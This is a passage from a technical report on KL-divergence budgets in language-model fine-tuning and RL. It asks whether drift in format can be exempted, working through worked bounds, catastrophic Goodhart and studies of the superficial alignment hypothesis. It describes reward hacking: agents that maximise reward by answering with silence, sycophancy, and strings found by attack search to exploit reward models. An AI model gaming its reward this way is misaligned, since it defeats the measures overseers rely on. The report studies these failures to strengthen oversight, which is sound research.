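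GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and judged which teacher was better. It preferred the unoptimized model to the 20-nat agents in 89 percent of pairs and to the 10-nat agents in 85 percent, and it preferred the 10-nat agents to the 20-nat agents in 82 percent. Cohen and colleagues also doubled the episode length while keeping the total budget fixed, which halved the divergence per token. Empty lines were about as frequent as before for the 10-nat agents and more frequent for the 20-nat agents. They conclude that developers should think in terms of total divergence rather than divergence per token.

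Cohen and colleagues also give a rough argument that the agents had moved further from human behaviour than from the model's. Always producing a behaviour that the reference policy shows once in 22,000 samples adds about 10 nats of KL divergence. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, but this is a guess, as they did not search the data.

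The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single spacing because it left room for more student replies and so increased their reward, even though line spacing looks like pure format. The 10-nat agents' budget was too small for this change. If the budget had exempted line spacing, they could have made the change and still used all 10 nats for silence.

The experiment is small, and its reward is easy to exploit. Cohen and colleagues say that it doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. The experiment also had no SFT model, so it provides no direct evidence about drift during fine-tuning. But it does show that 10 or 20 nats can be enough to ruin a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to defend large exemptions from a budget of that size by arguing that the limit on the remaining drift is still tight.

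### When no budget is small enough

The bound √(2σ²·KL) on the rise in the proxy's mean error assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine the case where they aren't. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Incomes and financial returns are common examples.

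If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target M and any KL budget, however small, some policy within the budget has an average proxy reward above M. Such a policy raises the probability of a reward above a high threshold t to c/t, for a fixed c, so these responses add at least c to the average. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most about (c/t) × log(1/P), where P is the probability of exceeding t under the reference policy. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

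Suppose the reference policy's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, and a new policy raises it to 10/t. With t at 10,000, the new policy gets such a reward once in a thousand responses, and its divergence from the reference policy is 0.02 nats. With t at a million, it gets one in 100,000 responses, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. The average proxy reward rises by about 10 or more in both cases. If the large rewards are errors and true utility is light-tailed, the new policy's true utility ends up no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

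With light tails, a small budget limits how far the average can move. Kwa and colleagues also show that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises utility without bound.

They tested two open reward models to see which case applies: a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The smaller model's scores on random strings of tokens were roughly normally distributed, as were Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on 30,000 random strings were harder to classify. Because random sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for high-scoring strings with a method developed for attacking language models. The best string they found was so improbable that producing it in 1 percent of responses would use 13 nats of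 the KL budget and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

The reward models looked light-tailed, but the catastrophic case remains possible even though the tests did not find it. Kwa and colleagues note that light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them, and that their search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. The tail also depends on the policy that supplies the text, as Starling's different results on Llama's text and on random tokens illustrate, so a test on one model's responses may not apply to another's.

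Optimization can be unsafe even when reward errors have light tails. Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization with ordinary reward models, and Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because errors are not independent of utility. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of utility, but only middling responses have any error. The highest scores then come almost entirely from overrated middling responses, and selecting harder eventually stops raising utility.

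The result undermines the claim that a drift must be harmless because it is small in nats. It does not favour counting format in particular, because if errors are heavy-tailed, a strict count from the base model fails along with a lenient one.

### Who decides what is format

The total KL divergence between two models is fairly objective, because anyone who can run both models on an agreed set of prompts can estimate it and check someone else's figure. Splitting the total into format and content requires a judgement about what each change means, and developers usually make that judgement after training, when they know how much divergence they have to explain.

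Many changes could be classified as either format and style or substance. A shorter answer may have lost only padding, or it may have lost a warning. Replacing "this may help" with "this will help" changes both the tone and the medical claim. Length normally counts as format, but the silent teacher's empty lines, an extreme case of brevity, change what the response does because they never answer the question. A developer who has used 9 nats of a 6-nat budget can comply by classifying only 3 of them as format, and borderline cases like these make that easy to do.

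Small mistakes in the classification can matter too. A harmful response on one prompt in a thousand, as in the earlier example, adds only 0.014 nats. That is 0.14 percent of a 10-nat exemption for format, so a reviewer could confirm that 99 percent of the exempted divergence was format and still miss the harmful responses.

Training records alone can't establish that format drift is harmless. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study RL in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each response and sometimes accepts wrong ones. They consider a reviewer who has every prompt, response, reward, probability and gradient, but no independent information about which accepted responses are correct. This record would look the same if the correct and incorrect responses among those accepted swapped places, so no rule based on it alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors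 without sometimes sacrificing correct responses. They also apply this result to regularization methods, which include KL penalties. Their proof is about correctness, and a reader can often recognize format by looking. But format drift would be exempted because it is supposed to be harmless, which is a claim about true utility that neither the divergence nor the proxy reward can confirm.

The argument for counting all drift is strongest against exemptions that developers choose after training. Developers could instead choose the exempt changes before training and define them mechanically, for example as only the divergence at the end-of-turn token. That would remove most of the room for motivated judgement, but it would also make the exemption much smaller, and experiments would still need to test whether training on format affects content. Counting everything also has a drawback, because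 a total that depends on the choice of end-of-turn marker may be easy to verify but a poor measure of risk.

### Testing the SFT model instead

The best reply to these arguments is that developers can test the SFT model and measure the KL budget from it, since the bounds hold for any reference policy. If tests show that the SFT model produces some harmful behaviour at most once in a million samples, a 1-nat budget measured from that model caps the behaviour's rate after optimization at 9.5 percent, whatever the base model's rate. Base models are seldom trustworthy anyway, because they imitate all kinds of text, and the SFT model is closer to the model people will use.

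This reply refutes the claim that trust can only come from the base model, and it also makes the format argument unnecessary. A developer who has tested the SFT model doesn't need to show that fine-tuning changed only format, because the tests also cover changes in content. Pointing out that most of the drift was greetings and lists doesn't make up for a lack of testing.

The reply depends on how good the tests are, and ordinary tests are weakest on rare behaviour, for which they need very large samples. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple model of the problem. A reference policy nearly always gives a good output, which the proxy scores correctly, and occasionally gives one of many bad outputs, which the proxy overrates. Suppose bad outputs occur once in a thousand samples, with a true value of −1 and a proxy reward of +1, while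 good outputs score 0 on both. On the reference policy's own samples, the proxy's average error is only 0.002, so it looks well calibrated. Yet a policy 2.8 nats from the reference produces bad outputs half the time, and optimizing the proxy moves the model towards that policy.

Dandapanthula and colleagues recommend collecting expert labels on outputs that optimization could make common, rather than on typical outputs. In their experiments with clinical notes and a controlled test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), correcting the proxy with labels on the recommended outputs reduced reward hacking, while using labels on typical outputs did not. Tests of the SFT model therefore also have to look for errors that the next stage of training would amplify.

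Resetting the KL count also becomes dangerous if developers do it repeatedly. A single budget of 2 nats caps the behaviour that initially appears in one in a million samples at about 18 percent. Two budgets of 1 nat each, with the second measured from the policy that the first produced, allow it to reach 9.5 percent and then 68 percent. Repeated resets also weaken KL penalties. Each round of ideal optimization multiplies a response's probability by the same exponential of its proxy reward, so ten rounds with a reset after each produce the same policy as one round with a tenth of the penalty.

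Some developers reset the reference policy during training, sometimes with good results. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that resets led to better summaries and to policies on which the reward model was more accurate. They attribute this to resets steering training towards regions where the reward changes less sharply. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, starting each round from the previous round's policy did harm. Resets can evidently help, but developers have to justify each one with new tests, because after a reset the KL budget no longer limits how far the model has moved in total.

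## When the mathematics lets format be ignored

The bound √(2σ²·KL) on the rise in the proxy's mean error holds whichever features of a response cause the errors. If errors depend only on content, the total KL can be replaced by the smaller KL between the distributions of content alone. Subtracting the KL of the format change from the total does not, in general, give this content KL, and using the remainder in its place can hide a large rise in bad content.

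### Two ways to split the total

Treat each response as a pair (F, C), where F is its format and C its content, and suppose the two together determine the response. Write K for the total KL divergence of a new policy from the reference policy. Four other quantities matter:

- K(C) is the divergence between the two policies' distributions over content, ignoring format.
- K(F given C) is the divergence between their formats among responses with the same content, averaged over the content that the new policy produces.
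- K(F) is the divergence between their distributions over format, ignoring content.
- K(C given F) is the divergence between their contents among responses with the same format, averaged over the formats that the new policy produces.

The chain rule for KL divergence, a textbook identity restated in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026), gives

K = K(C) + K(F given C) = K(F) + K(C given F).

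The probability of a response is the probability of its content times the probability of its format given that content. It is also the probability of its format times the probability of its content given that format. The average log ratio of each product gives one of the two sums. Both K(F) and K(F given C) could be called "the divergence due to format", but they usually differ.

### Which part the bound can drop

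Suppose the proxy's error e depends only on content.

1. The average of e under either policy then depends only on that policy's distribution over content.
2. The variance factor σ² is the same whether e is treated as a function of the whole response or of its content, since its distribution under the reference policy is the same.
3. The derivation of the bound therefore works with the two content distributions in place of the two policies:

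rise in mean error ≤ √(2σ²·K(C)).

K(C) never exceeds K, because applying the same operation to samples from two distributions, such as discarding the format, cannot increase the divergence between them. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) notes that this result, the data processing inequality, holds for most standard divergences, not only KL. By the chain rule for KL, ignoring format lowers the measured divergence by exactly K(F given C).

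A developer who subtracts K(F) instead gets K(C given F), and the bound does not hold for that quantity. K(C given F) can be zero even when the content has changed a great deal.

The cap on rare events needs no assumption about the proxy. Whether a response contains working instructions for a poison depends only on its content, so the cap holds with K(C) in place of K. If such a response has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, its probability can rise to about 37 percent with a divergence of 4.5 nats, and to about 3 percent with 0.31 nats.

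The saving depends on how much detail counts as content. Adding detail to C makes it more plausible that errors depend only on C, but it never lowers K(C) and tends to raise it. If C included every word, nothing would be left to exempt. At the other extreme, C could be the error itself. That choice gives the smallest divergence for which the argument works, but measuring that divergence requires knowing true utility.

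### The same 4.5 nats with and without a change in content

Suppose a base model answers medical questions in chat format 1 percent of the time and in plain text otherwise, while the SFT model uses chat format 99 percent of the time. Within each format, the two models have the same distribution over content, so K(C given F) is zero. Measured from the base model, the SFT model's total divergence is then

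K = K(F) = 0.99 × log(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.50 nats.

Suppose we classify content only as good or bad, where bad means false reassurance. If 5 percent of responses in each format are bad, both models give false reassurance 5 percent of the time, and K(C) is zero.

Now suppose that 30 percent of responses are bad in chat format and 5 percent in plain text. The base model's overall rate is 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.25 percent. The SFT model's rate is 0.99 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.05, or 29.75 percent. The divergence between the content distributions is

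K(C) = 0.2975 × log(0.2975/0.0525) + 0.7025 × log(0.7025/0.9475) ≈ 0.31 nats.

| | Bad content equally common in both formats | Bad content more common in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Bad content, base model | 5% | 5.25% |
| Bad content, SFT model | 5% | 29.75% |
| Total K | 4.50 nats | 4.50 nats |
| K(F) | 4.50 nats | 4.50 nats |
| K(C given F) | 0 | 0 |
| K(C) | 0 | 0.31 nats |
| K(F given C) | 4.50 nats | 4.20 nats |

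Suppose the proxy overrates every bad response by one point and makes no other errors. The errors lie in an interval of width 1, so we can take σ² to be 1/4. With the total divergence, the bound on the rise in mean error is 1.5 points, which is useless because the mean error cannot rise by more than 1. With K(C), the bound is zero when the rates are equal, and the actual rise is also zero. When the rates are unequal, the bound is 0.39 points and the actual rise is 0.245.

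A developer who subtracts K(F) from the total gets zero whether the rates are equal or unequal, and would conclude that only the format had changed even when false reassurance had become nearly six times as common. Comparing the two models within chat format would also miss the increase, because a base model prompted into that format also gives false reassurance 30 percent of the time. The increase appears only in a comparison with the base model's ordinary output.

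Even the correct figure, 0.31 nats, needs careful reading, because it is less than the divergence of best-of-3 but corresponds here to a change that any doctor would notice.

### What has to be true for an exemption

Format drift uses none of the budget only when the proxy's error does not depend on format and the content does not change along with the format. The first condition allows K(C) to replace K, and the second makes K(C) zero. If only the first holds, a developer can still leave out K(F given C) but has to count K(C) against the budget.

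Content can change along with format for two reasons. The base model may already produce different content in different formats, as in the example with unequal rates. Or the fine-tuning examples may change the content the model produces within a format, which would make K(C given F) positive. Both can happen at once and can partly cancel. Whether either happens in real models, and whether reward models score style incorrectly, are empirical questions.

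The condition on errors applies to the difference between proxy reward and true utility, so it can hold even if both depend on format. If a readable layout is worth one point to users and the proxy gives one point for it, the layout adds no error. But a proxy that ignores format will violate the condition if format matters to users.

This happens when another program has to read the output. A missing bracket can make a response worthless to that program, while a reward model trained on human judgements may score it as highly as a valid one. Tone can matter too, because the same false claim may persuade more people, and so do more harm, when it is made confidently rather than hesitantly. For uses like these, a developer has to treat the relevant feature as part of C or keep counting its divergence.

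### Errors that depend a little on format

The condition on errors will rarely hold exactly, but the bound degrades gradually. Let g(C) be the average error under the reference policy among responses with content C. Suppose that, for every C, the errors of responses with that content are sub-Gaussian around g(C) with variance factor s². Applying the bound once to g(C) and once among responses with the same content, then averaging, gives

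rise in mean error ≤ √(2σ²·K(C)) + √(2s²·K(F given C)).

Format drift therefore still counts in the bound, but with a reduced weight that depends on s. In the example with equal rates, K(C) is zero and K(F given C) is 4.50 nats. With σ set to 1, the original bound allows a rise of 3.0, while the new bound allows 0.3 if s is 0.1 and 1.5 if s is 0.5. Exempting format drift entirely amounts to claiming that s is zero. A developer who has measured an upper limit on s could justify a partial exemption.

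Estimating s is harder during optimization than after fine-tuning. When developers exempt format drift in describing the effects of supervised fine-tuning, they change the description of a model that already exists. In RL, the penalty helps determine which model training produces. If the penalty covers only K(C), the policy isn't penalized for its choice of format, and the optimal policy gives each piece of content whichever format the proxy scores highest.

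Suppose the proxy adds two points for a bulleted list and users don't care about lists. With a full KL penalty of weight β, the ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of using a list for given content by exp(2/β). If format is exempt from the penalty, the ideal policy always uses a list unless another format scores higher, and its average reward includes the full two points of error. It may also find formats that the reference policy almost never produces, where nobody has measured how the proxy behaves. Exempting format inside the RL objective therefore requires evidence about every format the policy could reach, including those that look nothing like the demonstrations.

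### Data processing in the analysis of best-of-n

Mroueh uses the data processing inequality to prove that the divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n−1)/n.

1. Best-of-n selects by proxy reward alone, so among responses with a given reward it has the same distribution as the reference policy. One random procedure can therefore turn rewards back into responses for both policies. By data processing, the divergence between their responses is at most the divergence between their rewards.
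2. Each reward has the same distribution as a non-decreasing function of an exponential random variable, and the best of n rewards has the same distribution as that function applied to the largest of n such variables. A second use of data processing shows that the divergence between the rewards is at most the divergence between the exponential variables.
3. A direct calculation shows that the divergence between the exponential variables is log n − (n−1)/n.

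Mroueh's proof assumes that the random procedure in step 1 exists, whereas Beirami and colleagues had required every response to have a different reward.

Step 1 shows that the divergence between responses cannot exceed the divergence between proxy rewards. The reverse also holds because the proxy reward is a function of the response, so the two divergences are equal. Best-of-n therefore produces no drift unrelated to the proxy reward, which makes its format drift harder to dismiss as a side effect than format drift in RL.

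Mroueh's result does not show that format can be ignored, because the proxy reward is not the same as content. Suppose a proxy scores only layout. If layout and content are independent under the reference policy, best-of-n does not change the content distribution, so K(C) is zero for every n. All of the divergence is format drift, and if users don't care about layout, all of the gain in proxy reward is error. Mroueh's proof holds for this proxy as well as for a good one. Exempting format requires the further assumption that errors depend only on content.

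### Narrower measures in recent theory

Several recent papers replace full KL divergence with a more selective measure. None of those discussed here proves a bound on language model overoptimization that leaves out format, though two make arguments close to the one above.

KL divergence does not account for meaning. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked what is in a picture of a small cat. Switching from "cat" to "kitten" can add as much KL as switching from "cat" to "table". The paper instead penalizes a smoothed version of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other, given a chosen distance between each pair of tokens. In the paper's dialogue tests, policies trained with this penalty did better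 than those trained with a KL penalty.

A developer could define the distance between responses so that two greetings are almost zero apart. If the proxy's error changed slowly with this distance, mean error would rise by at most the error's maximum rate of change times the average distance the responses moved. But similarity in meaning does not guarantee similar errors. Two responses that recommend different doses of the same drug may be close together even though one dose is lethal.

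In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measure distance inside the reward model. They train it to compress each response into an internal representation that keeps what predicts human preferences and discards the rest. During RL, they penalize responses whose representations lie far from those of the SFT model's responses. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 had identified as exploiting the reward model appeared as outliers in this representation. They also claim to prove that their penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic form of RL in the representation space.

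This penalty would not count a change of wording that the representation discards, which resembles an exemption for format. However, the data processing argument holds only if the error is a function of what the developer keeps. The proxy reward is a function of this representation, but true utility need not be, so the error can depend on features that the compression removed. And if annotators prefer long answers for bad reasons, the compression may keep length because it predicts their choices.

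*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the chain rule to responses that an automatic checker sorts into correct and incorrect. This splits KL(π_ref ‖ π) into three terms, for the overall rate of correct answers, the relative probabilities among correct answers, and the relative probabilities among incorrect answers. The method penalizes only changes among the correct answers. Its ideal policy always answers correctly and keeps the reference policy's mix of correct solutions, whereas a full KL penalty holds the rate of correct answers below 100 percent. The method aims to preserve a model's existing abilities rather than limit overoptimization, but it shows that developers can train with one term of a chain-rule split when a program can sort the responses.

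Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, do prove a bound on true reward. They assume that proxy and true reward have a correlation r above zero over the situations and actions that arise under the reference policy, and that the new policy does nothing the reference policy never does. With each reward measured in its own standard deviations under the reference policy,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

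Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of π/π_ref under the new policy, minus 1. It penalizes responses that are rare under the reference policy much more heavily than KL does. In the medical example with unequal rates, χ² is 97 for whole responses and 1.2 for content alone, so leaving out format would divide the square root in the penalty by about nine.

Laidlaw and colleagues add that the theorem also holds for a divergence over situations alone, ignoring actions, if the reward does not depend on the action. As with format, a feature that doesn't affect the reward can drop out of the divergence. They tested this narrower measure in four simulated control problems, and it improved on the reference policy in all of them. It beat the measure that includes actions in just one, a simulation of pandemic policy, and did clearly worse in traffic control and glucose monitoring. They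 didn't test it on language models, because they treat a chatbot's whole response as a single action.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy and ask how bad the worst of them could be. With g for the gain in proxy reward, and both rewards again in standard deviations, their bound is

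gain in true reward ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

The penalty is smaller than the full χ² because it subtracts g², the policy's movement along the proxy reward. Everything uncorrelated with the proxy stays in the penalty, including any format change that the proxy ignores, because the worst-case true reward might depend on it. To exempt format, a developer therefore has to know something about what true utility depends on, not only that the proxy correlates with true reward.

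A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. A policy change that leaves the average of every feature the same then isn't penalized, so leaving format off the list would exempt it. Liu and colleagues also evaluated their policies on features absent from training, such as the political cost of pandemic restrictions. The policies trained with the feature assumption did worse on this test, while those trained without it lost very little.

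## How much of the measured drift is format

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 example responses and obtained a capable assistant. In their paper, *LIMA*, they proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis* that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users" (quoted in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, 2026).

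Many people take this to mean that fine-tuning only changes format. In *Lecture 9* of his online course, Lambert recalls that around 2023 critics dismissed training on human feedback as "just style transfer". He thinks the field has partly outgrown that view, because open models such as Tülu 3 later improved at maths, coding and chat when developers trained them on preference comparisons.

Even if the hypothesis is true, the drift may not be format, because a KL budget limits changes in a model's output rather than in its knowledge. A base model can produce both true and false medical claims, and fine-tuning can change how often it produces each without adding to its knowledge.

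### Comparing two models token by token

Lin and colleagues looked for direct evidence using 1,000 prompts. A tuned model responded to each prompt, always choosing its most probable next token. At every position, they gave the base model the prompt and the response so far, and recorded how highly it ranked the token the tuned model chose. They called a position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

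The base Llama-2-7B model ranked 77.7 percent of its chat version's tokens first and 92.2 percent in the top three. The chat version was trained with RL as well as supervised fine-tuning, so these figures cover more than the drift from supervised fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues also compared Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had only supervised fine-tuning, with their base models. In all three pairs, between 5 and 7 percent of positions were shifted. Shifted tokens were often words such as "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To", while most of the words that carried facts were at unshifted positions. The KL divergence was largest at the start of a response and shrank after that.

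Other work finds large divergences that are plainly format. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) located the positions where two models diverged most, relative to how unpredictable each model was, and sampled continuations from both. The continuations differed mainly in minor wording or in conventions such as Markdown heading styles. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that when answering school maths problems, the base version of Gemma4-31B spreads its probability over many first tokens, while the tuned version puts nearly all of it on one. Forcing the tuned model to start with one of its less likely first tokens hardly changed its accuracy, so its concentration on one opening looks like pure format.

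### Ranks are not nats

The total KL divergence is the sum, over all positions, of the average divergence between the two models' next-token predictions, given what the new model has written so far. We can infer little from a token's rank about how much its position adds to that total.

Suppose the base model gives its most likely token a 90 percent chance and tuning raises that to 99 percent. The token still ranks first, so the position counts as unshifted, but the divergence there is 0.07 nats. At Lin and colleagues' rate, a 200-token response has about 155 unshifted positions. If they all changed by this much, they would add 11 nats, which is more than the larger budgets discussed for best-of-n.

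The shifted positions could add much more. Raising a token's probability from 2 percent to 90 percent adds 3.2 nats, so 12 such positions in a 200-token response, or 6 percent of it, would add 38 nats. The token ranks alone don't show which positions account for most of the divergence, and the answer may differ between models.

Another limit is that Lin and colleagues examined only the tuned model's most probable response to each prompt, so they would almost certainly have missed a harmful response that was still rare after fine-tuning had made it more common.

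A low rate of shifted tokens is also compatible with a change in knowledge. *ADEPT* (2025) applied the same method to models given further pretraining to add mathematical knowledge. Ordinary further pretraining shifted 4.37 percent of tokens, and the paper's more selective training method shifted 1.24 percent. Both figures are below the 5 to 7 percent that Lin and colleagues found for chat tuning.

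### When the opening words decide the content

KL divergence averages over the tuned model's responses, so it is correct to compute it by giving the base model the tuned model's words. But this doesn't show what the base model would have written on its own. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the base model fluently produces the right answer once given the opening "Thank you for asking! The". Because the comparison stays within the tuned model's format, it can miss a change in content, as the within-format divergence K(C given F) did in the medical example.

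Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that most of the divergence due to safety training falls on the first few tokens, and that even a base model usually continues safely once its response begins as a refusal. A refusal therefore requires shifting very few tokens, even though it changes the whole response.

Lin and colleagues count refusals and safety disclaimers as stylistic changes. This report counts refusing as content, because it determines what the model does. Their classification affects their results, since 200 of their 1,000 prompts tested whether models would respond harmlessly. They found that "cannot" is one of the most frequently shifted tokens, which is therefore at least partly evidence of a change in content.

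Sorting tokens by word type doesn't solve the problem. *Imprinting* (2026) compares two teacher models, one that avoids harm and one that accepts it, and records which of their words diverge. The harm-avoiding teacher's divergence was concentrated on function words, such as articles and conjunctions. Under the stricter of the paper's two definitions of divergence, these words diverged at 2.2 times that teacher's overall rate, and content words at 0.8 times. A rule that classified function words as format would exempt much of this divergence from the budget, even though the two teachers differ in their attitude to harm.

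Word lists have a similar weakness. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) sorts tokens into style and maths to compare their KL divergence. Its style list includes "large", "small", "first" and "should", which would be reasonable for maths solutions but dangerous for instructions about medicines. A word's divergence can also vary from one sentence to the next. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a comparison of models before and after RL, "the" is among the most frequent words at high-divergence positions, but the great majority of its occurrences have low divergence.

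### Prompting a base model to match a tuned one

If fine-tuning mostly selects a format, a good prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues tested this without changing the model's weights. They used a fixed prompt called URIAL, which consists of general instructions and three example exchanges, about 1,000 tokens in all. The example answers open by engaging with the question, list their points and close with a summary.

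GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a simple template and 4.33 with URIAL, while its chat version averaged 4.47. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, above the official SFT model's 4.44. This is good evidence that base models can already produce most of what earns high ratings on these qualities, and it is consistent with viewing fine-tuning as conditioning.

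URIAL's result is weaker evidence that the change is only format. Its prompt instructs the model to be honest and harmless. In one of the prompt's three examples, a user asks for ways to torture a friend, and the response explains the ethical problem and suggests alternatives. With this prompt, Llama-2-7B's safety score rose from 1.57 to 4.29. The prompt evidently changed which requests the model would carry out, so a small intervention can produce a large change in content.

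The match is also much worse on tasks with checkable answers. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The base model solved 3.7 percent of them without URIAL and 4.9 percent with it, while the chat version solved 23.0 percent. Lin and colleagues say that coding and maths may still need fine-tuning.

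In one case, fine-tuning seems to have made a model less accurate. Asked whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name, the prompted Mistral base model correctly gave the new name, while the SFT model said the name had not changed. One example can't show how common such errors are, but these two answers differ in factual content.

### Retraining only the output layer

Chen and colleagues tried to separate superficial knowledge from the rest by training an adjustment to only the base model's last layer, which converts the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. They trained the adjustment to make the base model's predictions imitate the chat model's, and classed whatever the adjusted model could then do as superficial.

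The adjustment eliminated unsafe and toxic responses in the tests. Across the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2, it also recovered 58 percent of the chat models' improvement on GSM8K and 78 percent of their improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. KL divergence from the chat model fell close to zero over roughly the first ten tokens but remained higher later in the response.

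One example shows what the adjustment missed. Asked for the total price of some pastries, the adjusted model sets out the three subtotals as clearly as the chat model does, but it adds 204, 160 and 330 and gets 894. The chat model gets the correct total, 694, which differs by only one digit.

These results show that a change in one layer accounts for much of what tuning does. But "superficial" here describes where in the network the change occurs, so the results don't show that the same share is format. On TruthfulQA, the adjusted 7B model's score rose from 34 to 66 percent, which reflects a change in what the model asserts. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also object that superficial knowledge need not be confined to the last layer, and show that other small changes reach higher accuracy.

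### Measuring adaptation by program length

Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a more precise version of the hypothesis. They define a task's complexity, given a model, as the length in bits of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a chosen score. The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. Adaptation is superficial by this definition if a short program can reach a high score on a task that would otherwise need a very long one.

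Some of the programs they found are very short. None of their pretrained models solved more than 29.6 percent of GSM8K problems without help, but a 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2 percent. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations.

The best scores could require much longer programs. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, performance on GSM8K levelled off only at a program length of about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. After the developers' post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to either SmolLM3 or Olmo3-7B. That post-training included GSM8K's training data, which may explain part of the effect. These lengths are upper limits, because no procedure can establish that a program is the shortest possible.

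Program length measures how much information it takes to specify a change, whereas KL divergence measures how much the change alters the probabilities of responses. Either can be large while the other is small:

- A short prompt could make a model end every answer with the same 50-word slogan. If the base model gave each word of it a 10 percent chance on average (in the logarithmic sense), the slogan alone would add 115 nats.
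- Memorizing 10,000 random ten-digit phone numbers takes about 330,000 bits. If one prompt in a million asks for one of them, and the base model can only guess, the average divergence is about 0.00002 nats.

A short program can still make a harmful change, since an instruction to give false reassurance can be as short as an instruction to be polite. Cohen and colleagues' theorem connects program length with KL, but only for an idealized imitator. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' results support the claim that pretraining supplies most of the information a task needs, but that doesn't justify exempting the resulting drift from the KL budget, because going from under 30 to over 70 percent correct is a change in content.

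### What fine-tuning adds besides format

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) challenge the original hypothesis most directly in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following or multi-step reasoning. Performance kept rising, roughly as a power of the number of examples.

Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the mistakes Llama-3 models made on maths and multi-step questions. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 fine-tuning examples, but reasoning errors continued to fall. If the same holds for other fine-tuning, format should account for a larger share of the drift in very small runs, like the one behind *LIMA*, than in larger ones. This is an inference from error counts, because they did not measure KL divergence.

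They also compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, one fine-tuned on *LIMA*'s 1,000 general examples and the other on 1,000 maths examples. The general version solved 14.7 percent of GSM8K problems and the maths version 46.5 percent, yet GPT-4o preferred the general version's responses in 84.4 percent of comparisons. This is a reason for caution about the ratings that support URIAL, which also came from language models judging chat responses.

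Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a model can adapt to a task easily at one level of performance but need much more information to reach a higher one. That is a fair defence of their version of the hypothesis, but a developer estimating how much drift is format still has to account for the extra training needed to reach the higher level.

Fine-tuning can also teach facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that happened after Llama-3-8B's training data ended and fine-tuned the base model on a question about each. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 8 to 65 percent. Some of that gain is memorization, but accuracy on related questions that required a further step also rose, from 12 to 37 percent.

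Fine-tuning a model on new facts can damage its knowledge of old ones. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions. They first prompted the base model many times with each question and labelled the question unknown if the model never answered it correctly. Then they built equal-sized training sets with different shares of unknown questions and tested the resulting models on other questions.

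The models learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at peak performance, they had learned few of the unknown answers, and these did little harm. With longer training, they learned the rest and became less accurate on other questions. In a linear fit across all the runs, learning a training set of only known answers added 7.3 percentage points to test accuracy, and learning one of only unknown answers subtracted 8.3.

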